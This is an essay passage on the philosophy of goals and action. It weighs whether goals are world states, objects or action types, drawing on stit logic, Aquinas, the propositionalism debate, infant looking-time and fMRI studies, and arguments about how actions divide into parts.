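Someone who thinks all goals are world states has to find a state for goals like drinking or walking home. The simplest attempt is to reword "Ann intends to drink" as "Ann intends that she drink." The clause after "that" is true in some possible situations and false in others, so it defines a set G of the situations in which Ann drinks.

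The "that" form has advantages. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, mention someone whose goal is that the neighbour apologise for his rude behaviour. The neighbour would be the one apologising, so we can't name this goal by naming something its owner does, unless we stretch it to "get the neighbour to apologise". With "that", we can state it the same way as Ann's. We can also see at once when goals conflict. If Ann intends that she drink the last of the milk and Ben intends that he drink it, no state is in both sets.

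But the rewording can leave out the person whose goal it is. Suppose Ann glances at a mirror in a café and sees a woman with a half-finished drink, without realising that the woman is herself. She wants the woman to finish her drink so that the waiter can take the glass. The situations that would satisfy her are those in which Ann finishes her drink, yet she doesn't intend to finish it and doesn't reach for her glass.

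David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) solves this kind of problem by replacing sets of situations with sets of pairs, each made up of a situation and a person in it. Ann's intention to drink is then the set of all pairs in which the person drinks, and the wish about the woman in the mirror is now a different set. However, a set of pairs like this amounts to a property that a person can have, in this case the property of drinking. This is very close to what Hornsby calls a thing to do, so the solution leaves little difference between states and things to do.

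A further difficulty is that some goals are expressed with action verbs. "The table is clear" describes the state of a table, but "Ann drinks" describes an action, and it still does when "that" is put in front of it. Adding "that" shows that both kinds of goal can have the same logical form, but it doesn't identify a state of Ann or the glass that could replace the drinking.

### Seeing to it that

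The logicians Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed in *Seeing to It That* (1988) that "Ann opens the window" is equivalent to "Ann sees to it that the window is open". The clause after "that" describes the state, and "sees to it" is the same for every action. If this worked for all verbs, we could build every action type from a state and one general notion of agency, which logicians abbreviate to "stit".

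They define the notion with branching time, in which the future can continue in several ways from any moment. An agent's choice rules out some of these continuations and usually leaves others open. In the version that John Horty and Belnap published in 1995, Ann sees to it that p if p is true in every continuation her choice leaves open and was false in at least one continuation that was possible before she chose.

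Suppose Ann can pull a window open or leave it alone, and the wind may or may not gust. The window stays shut only if she leaves it alone and the wind doesn't gust. If she pulls, the window will be open whatever the wind does, and it could have stayed shut, so by pulling she sees to it that the window is open. If a gale were going to blow it open whatever she did, it could not have stayed shut, so she wouldn't have seen to it that it was open even if she had pulled.

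This is a much more exact version of the own-action clause, and it explains why Ben gets no credit for Carla's tidying. It is also very strict, because the agent's choice must guarantee the result. If an archer hits the target but a gust of wind could have carried the same shot wide, she didn't see to it that the arrow hit the target, though most of us would say that she hit it. Jan Broersen and others have since developed versions that use probabilities instead of guarantees.

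The analysis also suits result verbs such as "clean" better than manner verbs such as "wipe", which don't supply a state to put after "sees to it that". Belnap and Perloff's grammar allows "Ann sees to it that she wipes the table", but that sentence still contains the action verb. Even with result verbs, the analysis includes an agent's choice as well as a state.

### States that record history

A state can also include facts about the past, as the chess player's "I have won and did not cheat" does. If one person walked home and another took the bus, both are at home now, but only the first is in the state of having walked home. Some ordinary states also depend on the past. A woman is a widow only if her spouse has died, and a banknote is genuine only if the right bank issued it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives an example from chess. Whether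 a player may castle depends on whether the king or the rook has already moved, so two games can have the same pieces on the same squares and still be in different states.

Recording past events in the current state increases the number of possible states. Amir and colleagues imagine an animal that gets food only after visiting a series of places in the right order, with a time limit between one place and the next. If the current state has to contain everything relevant, it needs a yes-or-no marker for each place and a record of the times. Ten places give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of markers, and each further place doubles the number.

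A worse problem is that the claim that goals are world states can become empty. Suppose the state of the world includes a record of everything anyone has ever done. Different courses of events then always end in different states, so a set of states is in effect a set of histories. Every type of action has its own set of states. Strolling, for example, corresponds to the set of states whose record contains a stroll. The claim would then be true whatever people's goals were like, and it would no longer conflict with the claim that goals are types of action.

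To keep the disagreement alive, we have to limit what goes into the state. Call the way things are at the end, without any record of how they got that way, the snapshot. Take any two histories, h and h′, that end in the same snapshot. A goal is purely an end-state goal if it never matters which of the two took place:

if last(h) = last(h′), then h satisfies the goal exactly when h′ does

Here last(h) is the snapshot at the end of h. A clear table passes this test, because Ben doesn't mind how it got clear. Walking home fails, because someone who takes the bus can end up in the same armchair. Whether a goal passes depends on which features we include in the snapshot. For instance, if the walker only wants tired legs, his goal passes if the snapshot includes the condition of his legs. We therefore have to settle the list of features before we apply the test, and not add to it whenever a goal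 fails.

The same limit affects whether goals have parts. Uithol and colleagues accept that we could draw a part-whole hierarchy for a desired world state, made up of its objects and their properties and relations, but they object that it would describe the state and not the action needed to bring it about. This is right for states that are snapshots of a single moment. But the state of having walked home over the bridge includes having walked to the bridge and having crossed it, which match parts of the walk. A state of this kind has action-like parts only because we defined it by an action that already had them.

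Amir and colleagues give up the snapshot and define goals directly over histories. What they call an experience is a sequence of observations and actions, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. An agent can choose how to behave but can't choose everything that happens as a result, so each way of behaving makes some experiences more likely than others. A goal is a ranking of these probability distributions. Distributions that rank equally belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose. (Amir and colleagues take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group different things together as cups because they serve the same purpose.)

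In one example, someone can walk to the park by six routes. If she only wants to reach the park, the six are equally good and form a single telic state. If she also wants a coffee on the way, they split into routes that pass her favourite café and routes that don't. All six still end in the park, so a snapshot showing only her location at the end would not distinguish them.

One way to produce such a ranking is to pick a set of desirable experiences, such as all walks that pass the café, and to prefer whatever makes an experience in that set more likely. Amir and colleagues add a tolerance ε, because no real agent can notice tiny differences in probability. With a tolerance of 0.05, a 90 percent chance of passing the café counts as equal to 86 percent, and 86 to 82, but 90 doesn't count as equal to 82. So "equally good" no longer sorts everything into separate groups, and neither does the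 rule for when two outcomes are the same for the agent.

The theory can handle goals that are hard to describe as snapshots because its telic states contain actions. Amir and colleagues mention musicians who enjoy the patterns in the piece they are playing, and basketball players who enjoy moving in time with their teammates. A "state" in this sense isn't an alternative to an action type. Telic states also contain observations where the older definition had facts. If Ben wipes the table in the dark and never looks at it again, his experience may be the same whether or not the table is clean. He wanted a clean table, so a set of world states describes his goal better.

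### Keeping and avoiding

Some people already have what they want and are trying to keep it. A father whose baby has finally fallen asleep wants her to stay asleep, so the actual state is in G from the start. Kalis and colleagues quote a fuller version of Austin and Vancouver's definition of goals, which includes even biological set points such as body temperature. They also quote a narrower definition, which requires the individual to intend to attain the state through action. That would presumably exclude the temperature the body maintains by sweating, but not the warmth someone maintains by putting on a coat.

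The set G can still represent these goals, but the satisfaction condition must specify when the state has to be in G. Let sₜ be the state at time t. For an ordinary goal, such as clearing the table before dinner, sₜ must be in G at some time before dinner. For a maintenance goal, sₜ must be in G throughout the relevant period. The father can fail at any moment by dropping a saucepan, but he can't succeed until the nap is over.

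An avoidance goal is a kind of maintenance goal. If B is the set of bad states, such as those in which the driver has hit a cyclist, then avoiding B means always staying in G, the set of all other states. Keeping cyclists safe from one's car and avoiding hitting them are logically the same goal. In practice, G is huge and varied, so knowing that she should stay in it gives the driver little idea of where to steer until a cyclist comes into view.

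Maintenance and avoidance goals are both a problem for the own-action clause. If the baby sleeps for two hours while the father reads the paper, nothing he does keeps her asleep. Yet keeping her asleep is his goal, and he would get up to stop the dog barking. Harry Frankfurt describes a similar case in *The Problem of Action* (1978). A driver coasts downhill, content with the car's speed and direction, and does nothing to change them. Frankfurt says the driver is still guiding the car because he is ready to step in if something goes wrong. For these goals, then, the clause should require that the agent would act if the state were in danger, whether or not he ever has to.

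## Goals as objects

If someone asks what Ann is reaching for, the shortest answer is "the cup", which names an object but leaves out what Ann will do with it.

### The thing and having the thing

Someone who names an object as a goal may mean the object itself or attaining or possessing it. Thomas Aquinas drew this distinction around 1270 in *Man's Ultimate End*, a question from his *Summa Theologiae*, where he follows Aristotle in giving the word "end" both senses. A greedy man's end is money in the first sense and having money in the second.

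Aquinas used the distinction to answer whether other creatures share the ultimate end of human beings. He held that God is the end of everything, so they share it if the end is the thing itself. They don't share it if the end is attaining that thing, because in his view humans attain God by knowing and loving him, while other creatures can only resemble him in some way, for example by being alive. Similarly, Ann, Ben and Carla have one cup between them but want to do different things with it.

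In *Whether use regards also the last end*, Aquinas says that a miser's end is, strictly speaking, the money, because having money is good only if there is some good in money. But for the miser himself the end is getting it, since he seeks money only to have it. *What is happiness* adds that the miser can't get money just by willing it, or he would have it as soon as he wished for it, so he has to take hold of it somehow. Attaining something therefore always involves the person who attains it, whereas the money is the same whoever gets it.

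The miser is a convenient example because he wants nothing from his money beyond having it. Most people want money for some further purpose, and describing their goal as "having money" omits that purpose just as describing it as "money" does.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle draws a different distinction, between ends that are activities and ends that are products separate from the activities that produce them. His examples of ends include health for medicine, victory for strategy and a vessel for shipbuilding. Only the vessel is a physical object, so a product in his sense need not be one.

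Describing a goal as an object works best when the goal is to make the object, as with the shipbuilders' vessel. The vessel doesn't exist when they start work, and they have finished once it does. Naming the vessel comes close to fixing the satisfaction condition, because they want it to exist. Ann's cup existed before she wanted it, so she must want something more than its existence.

### Wanting the cup and wanting to have it

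Philosophers now discuss this as a question about the contents of mental states. In *Propositionalism without propositions, objectualism without objects*, Mendelovici (2017) defines propositionalism as the view that every state that is about something has a proposition as its content, which is the kind of thing a "that" clause expresses. Objectualism is the view that at least some of these states have objects, properties or kinds as their contents. For a propositionalist, when Ann wants the cup, what she really wants is that she have it, and a set of world states can satisfy that want.

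Everyday grammar favours the objectualists. *Advantages of Propositionalism* (Sinhababu, 2015) reviews their arguments before replying to them. Talbot Brewer observes that "desire" most often takes a direct object, as when someone desires a Harley Davidson. Michelle Montague lists sentences such as "Mary loves Nancy" and "she wants Nancy's car", and concludes that the propositionalists have the burden of proof. Paul Thagard thinks most mammals can't represent themselves or abstract relations such as causation, so a hungry animal must desire food and can't desire that it should have food.

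Sinhababu's first reply is that two people can desire the same object without having the same desire. Jenny wants to make love to the actor Johnny Depp, and Charles, a cannibal, wants to eat him. It would be bizarre to say that they have the same desire just because both desire Depp. Sinhababu's second reply is that a desire should explain what someone does. A dog called Rover desires some meat and another dog, Lassie. He tries to eat the meat and mate with Lassie, never the other way round, and a list of the objects he desires can't explain this. Against Thagard, Sinhababu argues that Rover doesn't need an abstract concept of eating, because whatever in Rover makes him try to eat the meat is enough to make his desire a desire to eat it.

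On this view, "Jenny desires chocolate" is shorthand. In Sinhababu's words, "desiring x is desiring that some x-involving state of affairs obtain". He admits that he has no formula for working out which state of affairs that is, so we have to know something about Jenny to tell.

Alex Grzankowski replies in *Limits of Propositionalism* that objectualists can accept most of this, because they also believe in propositional attitudes and can use them wherever an explanation needs finer distinctions. He also defends the inference, which Sinhababu rejects, that if Jenny likes Depp and Charles likes Depp, then there is someone they both like. In that sense they like the same thing, though in another sense they don't, because Jenny likes talking to him and Charles likes something else.

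But Grzankowski defends objectualism only for liking, loving, fearing and hating, and thinks extending it to desire may well be a mistake. He expects that a desire will always need a proposition if its role is to motivate someone or to determine when she will be satisfied. Montague doesn't directly attack the propositional view of desire either. Her main case is liking, which she thinks underlies all desires.

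For a theory of goals, this concession matters more than the rest of the dispute. A woman can like chocolate without ever having the goal of getting any. In one of Grzankowski's examples, someone skips a party because he expects only gin and hates gin. His hatred may well be directed only at gin, and it helps explain why he skips the party, but his goal is to stay away from the party. So even if objectualists are right about hatred, it doesn't follow that the object of an attitude is also the goal of the action it leads to.

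### Seeking a cup, but no particular cup

Seeking is a harder case for propositionalists, because anyone who seeks something has a goal, and the verb takes a direct object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs*, an entry by Graeme Forbes, discusses such verbs in detail. "Ann is seeking a cup" can mean two things:

specific: ∃x (x is a cup, and Ann seeks x)

unspecific: Ann seeks to make it true that ∃x (x is a cup, and Ann finds x)

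The symbol ∃x means "there is something, x, such that". On the specific reading, Ann wants a certain cup, while on the unspecific reading she would be happy with any cup. W. V. Quine's example of the unspecific reading was a man who wants a sloop, a kind of sailing boat, but no sloop in particular, only "relief from slooplessness".

On the unspecific reading, Ann isn't looking for any particular cup, and there may be no cups left in the house. People have also searched for the fountain of youth, which doesn't exist. If goals are objects, these searches either have no goal or have a kind of object as their goal. The second option is more plausible, but Ann can't pick up a kind of object.

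The second formula avoids the problem by following Quine, who paraphrased "look for" as "endeavour to find". The linguist Barbara Partee objected that search verbs differ in meaning, since groping for a cup and rummaging for one are different ways of looking for it. Later writers kept the original verb in the paraphrase, so "Ann gropes for a cup" becomes "Ann gropes to find a cup".

Partee also had evidence that is harder to explain away. "Physics will need some new computers next year" can mean either that the need will arise next year or that the physics department should get the computers next year. The second reading makes sense if the sentence contains a hidden "get" for "next year" to modify. If we put "shop for" in place of "need", only one reading is left, in which "next year" is when the department goes shopping. If "shop for" contained a hidden "find" or "buy", we would expect a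 second reading here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that the evidence for a hidden clause is strong for "need" and "want" but much weaker for search verbs.

Another approach, from the logician Richard Montague (a different Montague), does without the hidden clause. He let "a cup" be the direct object of the verb, but he had to give the phrase a very abstract meaning. In his system it stands for a property that other properties can have. For example, the property of being on the table has it if some cup is on the table. This may be a good account of the grammar, but it doesn't help someone who thinks that goals are things like cups, because a person looking for a cup isn't looking for a property of properties.

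I think the question of hidden words matters less for goals than it does for grammar.

Ann's search succeeds when she finds a cup, whichever account of the sentence is right. The purpose of searching is to find something, so the verb supplies the relation that the noun alone leaves out.

The specific reading also has difficulty with cases where someone doesn't recognize the object they are seeking. Lois Lane may be seeking Superman without seeking Clark Kent, although they are the same person. Similarly, Ann could be looking for her grandmother's cup and keep pushing aside a chipped one, not knowing it is the cup she wants. If the goal is the object itself, the chipped cup is her goal. A defender can accept this and say that only her representation of the goal is at fault. But then the representation, not the goal, explains why she pushes the cup aside.

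### A ball, a teddy and a hand

Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment with two toys strongly influenced psychologists' use of "goal" for an object. Hamilton and Ramsey describe the procedure in *How are the actions of triangles and people processed in the human brain?* Six-month-old babies watched an actor reach repeatedly for a ball on the left and ignore a teddy on the right. The toys then changed places for the test. The babies looked longer when the actor reached for the teddy, even though the hand moved to the same side as before. They didn't look longer when the actor reached to the new side for the ball.

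Babies of five, six and nine months responded this way to a human hand, but not to a rod or claw that made the same movements. This is evidence against the idea that they simply attend to whichever toy something touches, although babies are also much more familiar with hands than with claws.

The result fits several views of what the goal was:

| Possible goal | Reach for the ball on the new side | Reach for the teddy on the old side |
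|---|---|---|
| The ball | Same goal | New goal |
| Grasping the ball | Same goal | New goal |
| The ball being in the hand | Same goal | New goal |
| The left-hand side | New goal | Same goal |
| Grasping a toy | Same goal | Same goal |

The longer looks at the teddy are evidence against the last two rows, but the first three, which are the object, action and world-state forms of one goal, all make the same prediction. Uithol and Paulus are also cautious about what the babies understand. They argue that "action understanding" covers a mixture of association and prediction mechanisms, which generally don't lead an observer to attribute an intention to anyone. A baby might learn to associate the hand with the ball, and be surprised by the teddy, without having any idea what the actor wants.

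Experiments that record whether babies look ahead to a target before the hand arrives have had mixed results. Woodward had instead measured how long babies looked afterwards. In 2012, Erin Cannon and Woodward reported that 11-month-olds looked ahead to the toy the hand had grasped before, even after the toys had changed places. That year, Moritz Daum and colleagues compared the two measures in nine-month-olds. How long the babies looked depended on the toy, but where they looked ahead depended, if anything, on the location. The two measures agreed only in children over three. In 2019, Kerstin Ganglmayer and colleagues published replication attempts from two laboratories, in which infants expected the hand to repeat its earlier path rather than reach for the earlier toy.

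These failures make it harder to say that babies simply see the toy as the goal, because the same babies may follow the toy on one measure and the place on another. They don't overturn Woodward's result, which comes from a different measure.

### Repeated reaches in the scanner

Hamilton and Grafton (2006), in *Goal Representation in Human Anterior Intraparietal Sulcus*, adapted Woodward's design for adults in a brain scanner. They used repetition suppression, in which a brain area that responds to a feature of a scene responds less strongly when that feature repeats. Twenty volunteers watched 2.5-second films of a hand taking one of two objects. Each pair was a food and a tool or similar item, such as a cookie and a computer disk. From one film to the next, the hand took either the same object or the other one, along either the same path or a new one.

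Two places in the left intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain, responded less when the object was the same as in the previous film, whichever path the hand took. Only the one nearer the front was still significant after correcting for the number of places tested (p < 0.05). Repeating the path had no such effect there. Each film served as both a new and a repeated case, depending on what came before it, so differences between the films themselves can't explain the result.

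The hand might have gripped the two objects differently, so the area could have been responding to the grip rather than the object. Hamilton and Grafton had chosen objects of similar size and shape to reduce this risk. In a follow-up with 31 people, they varied the object and the grip separately, using a wine bottle and a dumb-bell. The front part of the sulcus again responded less to a repeated object, while other areas responded less to a repeated grip.

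This is good evidence that the area responds to something connected with the object, but weaker evidence that the object alone is the goal. Hamilton and Grafton define an immediate goal as a combination of an object and a sequence of actions, and they label one such goal "take-cookie". Because the hand always took the object, repeating the object also repeated the action of taking it and the state of having it. The area could also have been responding to what viewers expected the person to do next, since people eat cookies but not disks.

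Later results are mixed. According to Hamilton and Ramsey, the area responded the same way when a geometric shape replaced the hand, so its response doesn't seem to depend on seeing a hand grasp something. But when Hamilton and Grafton (2007) showed people films of a hand opening or closing a box, the area distinguished between the two outcomes. The object was a box in both cases, so at least some of the area's activity must reflect more than which object is involved.

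### Drinking from the cup or washing it

Naming an object often identifies a goal well enough, because most objects have a usual purpose. Hamilton and Ramsey point out that someone who picks up a banana probably wants to eat it, and someone who picks up a hammer probably wants to hit a nail. A cup is less helpful, because people wash cups and put them away as well as drink from them.

In the teacup study by Iacoboni and colleagues, viewers could infer whether drinking or cleaning up came next only from the other things on the table. Hamilton and Ramsey criticise the study because the two scenes may also have differed in complexity, and because there was no reason to expect a stronger response to drinking.

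An objectualist could say that Ann, who wants to drink, and Ben, who wants to wash up, have the same goal and pursue it for different reasons. Sinhababu considers this reply in the case of Jenny and Charles. He answers that their reasons must differ because their minds differ, and that the obvious candidate for this difference is that they want different things to happen. In our example, Ann would want to drink, which is an action type, and Ben would want the cup to be clean, which is a world state.

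Adding a verb doesn't settle everything, either. Grzankowski notes that Charles might not be satisfied if he ate Depp covered in wasabi, and that propositionalists therefore have trouble specifying desires too. Ann may want to drink from the cup, but not if it contains yesterday's tea. Still, if her goal is "drinking from the cup", we have some idea of when she has succeeded, even if we have to add conditions. If her goal is just "the cup", we can't tell whether she has finished once it is in her hand. If she carries it to the sink and turns on the tap, we still don't know whether she is about to fill it or scrub it.

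## Dividing an action into parts

Suppose Ann's goal is to drink from the cup. We can't find the smaller goals within that goal by listing the parts of the cup, because a handle isn't something Ann can do. Uithol and colleagues base their argument about part-whole hierarchies on this point.

### The same-kind argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The parts of a whole are of the same kind as the whole.
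2. In a part-whole hierarchy, everything below the top is part of the top.
3. In a tree of subactions, everything below the top is a type of action.
4. So if a tree of subactions is a part-whole hierarchy, its top is a type of action too.

A cup or a clear table can't be at the top, because neither has parts like opening a fridge.

"Kind" in step 1 must be broad, since a handle is part of a cup but isn't a cup, and opening a fridge can be part of fetching milk but isn't fetching milk. Uithol and colleagues write of a similar "ontological" nature, by which they seem to mean that physical things have physical parts and actions have actions as parts.

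An action can have parts that aren't themselves actions. When Ben makes tea, he fills the kettle, switches it on and later pours the water, but the water heats up by itself. Its heating up is part of making the tea, though it isn't an action of Ben's. Ma (2021), in *Agency in Compound Action*, treats boiling a kettle in a similar way. What happens after someone switches the kettle on is just a natural result of doing so, yet they haven't boiled the water until it boils. Pietroski (1998), in *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency*, proposes that a shooting is a complex event whose parts include both actions and their effects. When Booth shot Lincoln, the shooting would include his pulling the trigger and presumably the bullet's flight.

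So an action can have parts that aren't actions. But the argument goes from the parts to the whole, and there are exceptions in that direction too. When hundreds of people withdraw their savings on the same morning, each withdrawal is an action, but the resulting bank run isn't anyone's action. Or suppose Carla wants there to be a party at her house. The guests' eating and dancing will be parts of the party, but hardly parts of anything Carla does, even if she throws it.

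A weaker version of step 1 still holds, namely that anything that has actions as parts must itself go on over time. This rules out the cup and a clear table at a single moment. But it doesn't rule out parties or football matches, so it can't show that only a type of action can be at the top.

That conclusion also requires that one person does all the parts and that a single intention unites them. Ma takes this condition from Hornsby, who calls such a whole a compound action. Ma contrasts compound actions with walking, eating a snack and listening to music at the same time, which don't add up to a further action because no single intention unites them. With this condition, Uithol and colleagues are right about trees like the one for fetching milk. But then the intention makes the whole an action, and the claim that wholes and parts are of the same kind contributes little to the argument.

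### Four relations in the milk tree

Even if fetching milk is the right kind of thing to have actions as parts, not everything that people draw below it is one of its parts. A line in the tree can stand for at least four relations:

| Relation | Upper item | Lower item | Does the lower item happen during the upper one? | Is the lower item enough for the upper one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal part | Fetching milk | Walking to the fridge | Yes, for some of the time | No |
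| By-relation | Opening the fridge | Pulling the door | Yes, for all or nearly all of the time | Yes, unless the door sticks |
| Means to an end | Fetching milk | Buying milk the day before | No | No |
| Specification | Fetching milk | Fetching milk on foot | Yes, for all of the time | Yes, always |

**Temporal part.** Walking to the fridge takes up some of the time Ben spends fetching the milk, and other steps take up the rest. Some parts may last as long as the whole. Ma discusses an example from the philosopher Anton Ford, in which Ford carries a bag of groceries home. Ford counts holding the bag and walking home as two parts of carrying it home, and both last all the way. Ma objects that holding the bag keeps things as they are, so it may not be an action. Ma also thinks that simultaneous parts with the same end are aspects of one change, like the growth of roots and trunk as an acorn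 becomes an oak. But Ford could put the bag down and keep walking, or stand still and keep holding it, which is a good reason to count holding and walking as two things he is doing.

If Ben opens the fridge by pulling the door, he may have performed only one action. Davidson counts the pulling and the opening as the same action, so the pulling can't be a smaller part of the opening. Goldman counts them as two acts, but it doesn't follow that one is part of the other. Pietroski proposes that the pulling and the door's movement are both parts of the opening.

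Kelley argues in *How to perform a nonbasic action* that what we do as a means can cause a further action rather than constitute it. Philosophers usually think that if someone votes by raising her arm, raising her arm constitutes the voting. If Kelley is right, some by-relations belong in a causal hierarchy.

We can't tell from the word "by" whether one action is part of another or the same action under a different description. In the milk tree, someone gets up by bending forward, pushing off and so on, and these are parts of getting up. Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, follows Michael Thompson in contrasting two cases. Breaking an egg can't be the same action as making an omelette, because there is more to making an omelette than breaking an egg. Flipping a switch and turning on the light, however, may be one action under two descriptions.

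**Means to an end.** Ben bought the milk so that he could have a glass later, but he finished buying it before he began to fetch it. At the shop, he wouldn't have said that he was fetching a glass of milk from the fridge. Ma discusses a similar example from Anscombe, in which someone travels to London to make an uncle change his will. On the train, this person would say what the journey is for, but not "I am making my uncle change his will", because the journey contributes only a little and there is no regular way of making an uncle do this.

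A part of an action doesn't have to be a means to it, either. Hornsby, in *Basic Activity*, describes a woman who goes for a run with no distance in mind. After a quarter of a mile she notices distance markers on the track and decides to run a mile. The first quarter is part of her mile, but she didn't run it in order to run a mile.

Fetching milk on foot is a specification, or kind, of fetching milk, as scarlet is a kind of red. If Ben has fetched milk on foot, he has fetched milk, but he can do a part of it, such as walking to the fridge, without ever fetching any. *Reaching Into the Unknown* (Gozli and Dolcini, 2018) gives the example of going home from work by driving, walking or taking a helicopter, which are different actions that fulfil the same higher-level intention.

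Whether the branches of a tree are parts or specifications matters in practice. Ben has to do every part of an action, but only one of its specifications, which are different ways of doing it. If we treated walking to the fridge and driving there as parts, he would have to do both.

### From the switch to comfortable reading

In Gozli and Dolcini's example of a hierarchy, someone flips a switch by hand, turns on a light bulb, makes the room brighter and makes reading more comfortable. They put flipping the switch at the bottom and comfortable reading at the top. The levels are outcomes ordered from those nearest the agent's body to those further away in space and time, not steps in the action.

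A recipe has a different structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes how to make a salad: chop some hazelnuts, slice three persimmons, add watercress and toss it all with the dressing. A cook who stops after the persimmons has done two of the four steps and has two left. The reader, however, has nothing left to do after flipping the switch. If the room stays dark, the cause is a fault in the bulb or wiring, not a step she left out.

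According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe and her successor Candace Vogler differ in a similar way. Anscombe's man at the pump performs a single activity, which she describes in ever wider contexts. Vogler is more interested in sequences of distinct activities, such as the steps of the recipe.

Gozli and Dolcini nevertheless claim that lower goals partly constitute higher ones. They base this on Hommel's model of a task in which people press one of two buttons. In Hommel's version, the goal acts from outside to favour one press over the other. Gozli and Dolcini redraw the model so that activating either lower goal suppresses the other, and this mutual inhibition is part of the higher goal.

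This is a reasonable claim about goal representations, because brain states can suppress one another, but it doesn't apply to the goals themselves. For example, a finger movement can make a room brighter, but it isn't part of the brightness.

Gozli and Dolcini's example of going home raises a further problem. They say that driving and walking home fulfil the same intention, but if driving were part of having the goal of getting home, someone who drives and someone who walks would have different higher goals. Elsewhere they say, more plausibly, that the higher and lower goals are integral parts of the same action, which would be a different action if either goal changed. Ben's getting home on Tuesday may consist in his driving home, even though getting home doesn't require a car.

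Gozli and Dolcini support their view with an experiment by Borhani and colleagues, in which pressing a button delivered a painful stimulus. Participants either chose the button or followed an instruction, and either pressed it themselves or let an experimenter push their finger down. The evidence that they felt responsible for the outcome was strongest when they both chose the button and pressed it themselves. Choosing and pressing together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

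Gozli and Dolcini take this to mean that choosing the button and moving the finger can't vary independently, because they correspond to goals at two levels of one action. The result fits that view, but it isn't evidence that one goal is part of the other, because two separate causes can also strengthen each other's effects, as alcohol and sleeping pills do.

They make better use of the hierarchy when they argue that exploration has goals. Psychologists distinguish exploring from exploiting a known way of getting something, and sometimes describe exploring as acting without a goal. In Hommel's model, exploration begins when the link between a higher goal and the lower ones weakens and the lower goals inhibit each other less strongly.

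Gozli and Dolcini reply that an explorer still has lower goals. A woman who tries a new way home wants to cross this street and turn at that corner. She may also have a vague higher goal, such as finding something interesting. If she discovers a café, she may start taking that route for the coffee.

The same point applies to an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people moved a dot on a screen. Some participants had to hit a square with the dot, and in what the researchers called the "no-goal condition", people could move it as they liked. Participants had a stronger sense of agency when there was no square. Gozli and Dolcini point out that people in the "no-goal condition" still had the goal of controlling the dot.

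This reply is convincing, and it requires only that people can have goals at one level without having a definite goal at the next. It doesn't require lower goals to constitute higher ones. Someone who wanders through a strange town crosses many streets intentionally, but the crossings needn't be steps in any larger action she has planned.

### Many ways to fetch milk

So far, "part" has mostly meant part of what someone does on a particular occasion. Uithol and colleagues, however, say that goals stated as types of action have parts. A type doesn't take any time, so it can't have a beginning and an end as Ben's trip to the kitchen does. We could define its parts through its tokens:

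S is part of type T if every performance of T has a performance of S as a part

On this definition, fetching milk has very few parts. Opening the fridge isn't one, because someone may have left the milk on the counter, and neither is getting up, because Ben may already be standing. The only parts left might be getting hold of the milk and bringing it back, and Ben would learn little from these about how to fetch it.

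Replacing "every" with "some" would instead count too many actions as parts. Someone has probably fetched milk by ringing a neighbour's doorbell, so ringing a doorbell would be part of fetching milk even when there is milk in the fridge.

It makes more sense to assign the parts to a method of fetching milk. Uithol and colleagues' tree describes one such method, for a person sitting in a chair with armrests while the milk is in a closed fridge in the kitchen. We can't work out this tree from the words "fetch milk" alone. Planning programs often store several methods for the same task.

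Some types of action do determine their parts. In one of Small's examples, people make a Gibson cocktail by mixing a Martini and garnishing it with a cocktail onion. Anyone who leaves out the onion has made a Martini. Small also says that a skier who changes direction by the wrong movements hasn't made a short parallel turn, even if she ends up going the right way. The more a type of action specifies the method, the fewer sets of parts it allows. We can therefore infer little about the parts from verbs that only name a result, such as "open" and "clean".

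### When the milk has run out

On another day, Ben gets up, walks to the kitchen and opens the fridge, but there is no milk. These three actions would normally be parts of fetching milk, but he hasn't fetched any, so there is no act of fetching for them to be parts of.

English marks such cases with the difference between "was doing" and "did". If a phone call interrupts a cook and she never finishes, she can truthfully say "I was making a salad" but not "I made a salad". Small's example is someone who was crossing the street but never crossed it.

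Hornsby uses this difference to separate activity from action. In another of her examples, a runner sets out to run a mile but twists her ankle and stops. According to Hornsby, the runner was engaged in the activity of running a mile, but there was no action of running a mile. The running she did before she stopped was still an event. Similarly, getting up and walking to the kitchen are parts of the trip Ben made, but they aren't parts of an act of fetching milk.

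We still need to explain what made his walk a step towards milk, because he could have begun in the same way if he had wanted butter. Small answers that the agent's intention makes the difference. He adds that to be really doing something, and not merely trying, the agent must also know how to do it, so that success would be no accident.

An interrupted action therefore has parts in much the same sense as an unfinished bicycle. Two wheels and a saddle on a mechanic's bench are parts for the bicycle she means to build, even before there is a bicycle. The milk tree applies to Ben's plan whether or not there is any milk, but it applies to the fetching itself only on the days when he succeeds. On other days, he may move in exactly the same way until he has opened the fridge.

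### Whether the division ever stops

The milk tree stops at motor acts, but Michael Thompson argued in *Life and Action* (2008) that we can always divide an action further. Hornsby and Small discuss his argument, which starts with a man who intentionally pushes a stone from point α to point ω.

Point β is about halfway along the path. As the man sets off, it is just as true that he is pushing the stone to β as that he is pushing it to ω. If a curtain hid everything beyond β and someone asked why he was pushing the stone there, he could answer that he was pushing it to ω. So Thompson sees no reason to deny that the man is intentionally pushing the stone to β, and that he is doing so because he is pushing it to ω.

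We can then repeat the argument for a point γ halfway from α to β, and so on without end. Thompson extends the argument to bodily movements, since an arm that goes up also travels from one position to another. He concludes that intentionally moving something somewhere always begins with a shorter act of the same sort. Small thinks the argument applies even when nothing moves. For example, someone who waits for a bus from noon until 12:07 also waits from noon until 12:02.

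The philosopher Kieran Setiya objects that the man doesn't care whether the stone goes through β. The man foresees that it will, but that doesn't make it one of his means. Hornsby adds that the man may not know where a given point on the path is. If someone had told him beforehand to stop there, he would have had to find out where it was. To push the stone to his front door, he only has to keep track of where it is going and recognise the door when he gets there.

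Hornsby's main objection concerns what counts as a separate action. If we stop a film of a man buttering toast at different moments, we see longer or shorter stretches of buttering. It would be odd to say that he intentionally did a different thing for every moment at which we might have stopped the film. The stretches are real, but we chose where they end. The woman who decided to run a mile only after running the first quarter of it is a problem for Thompson too, since her reason for running that quarter wasn't that she was running a mile.

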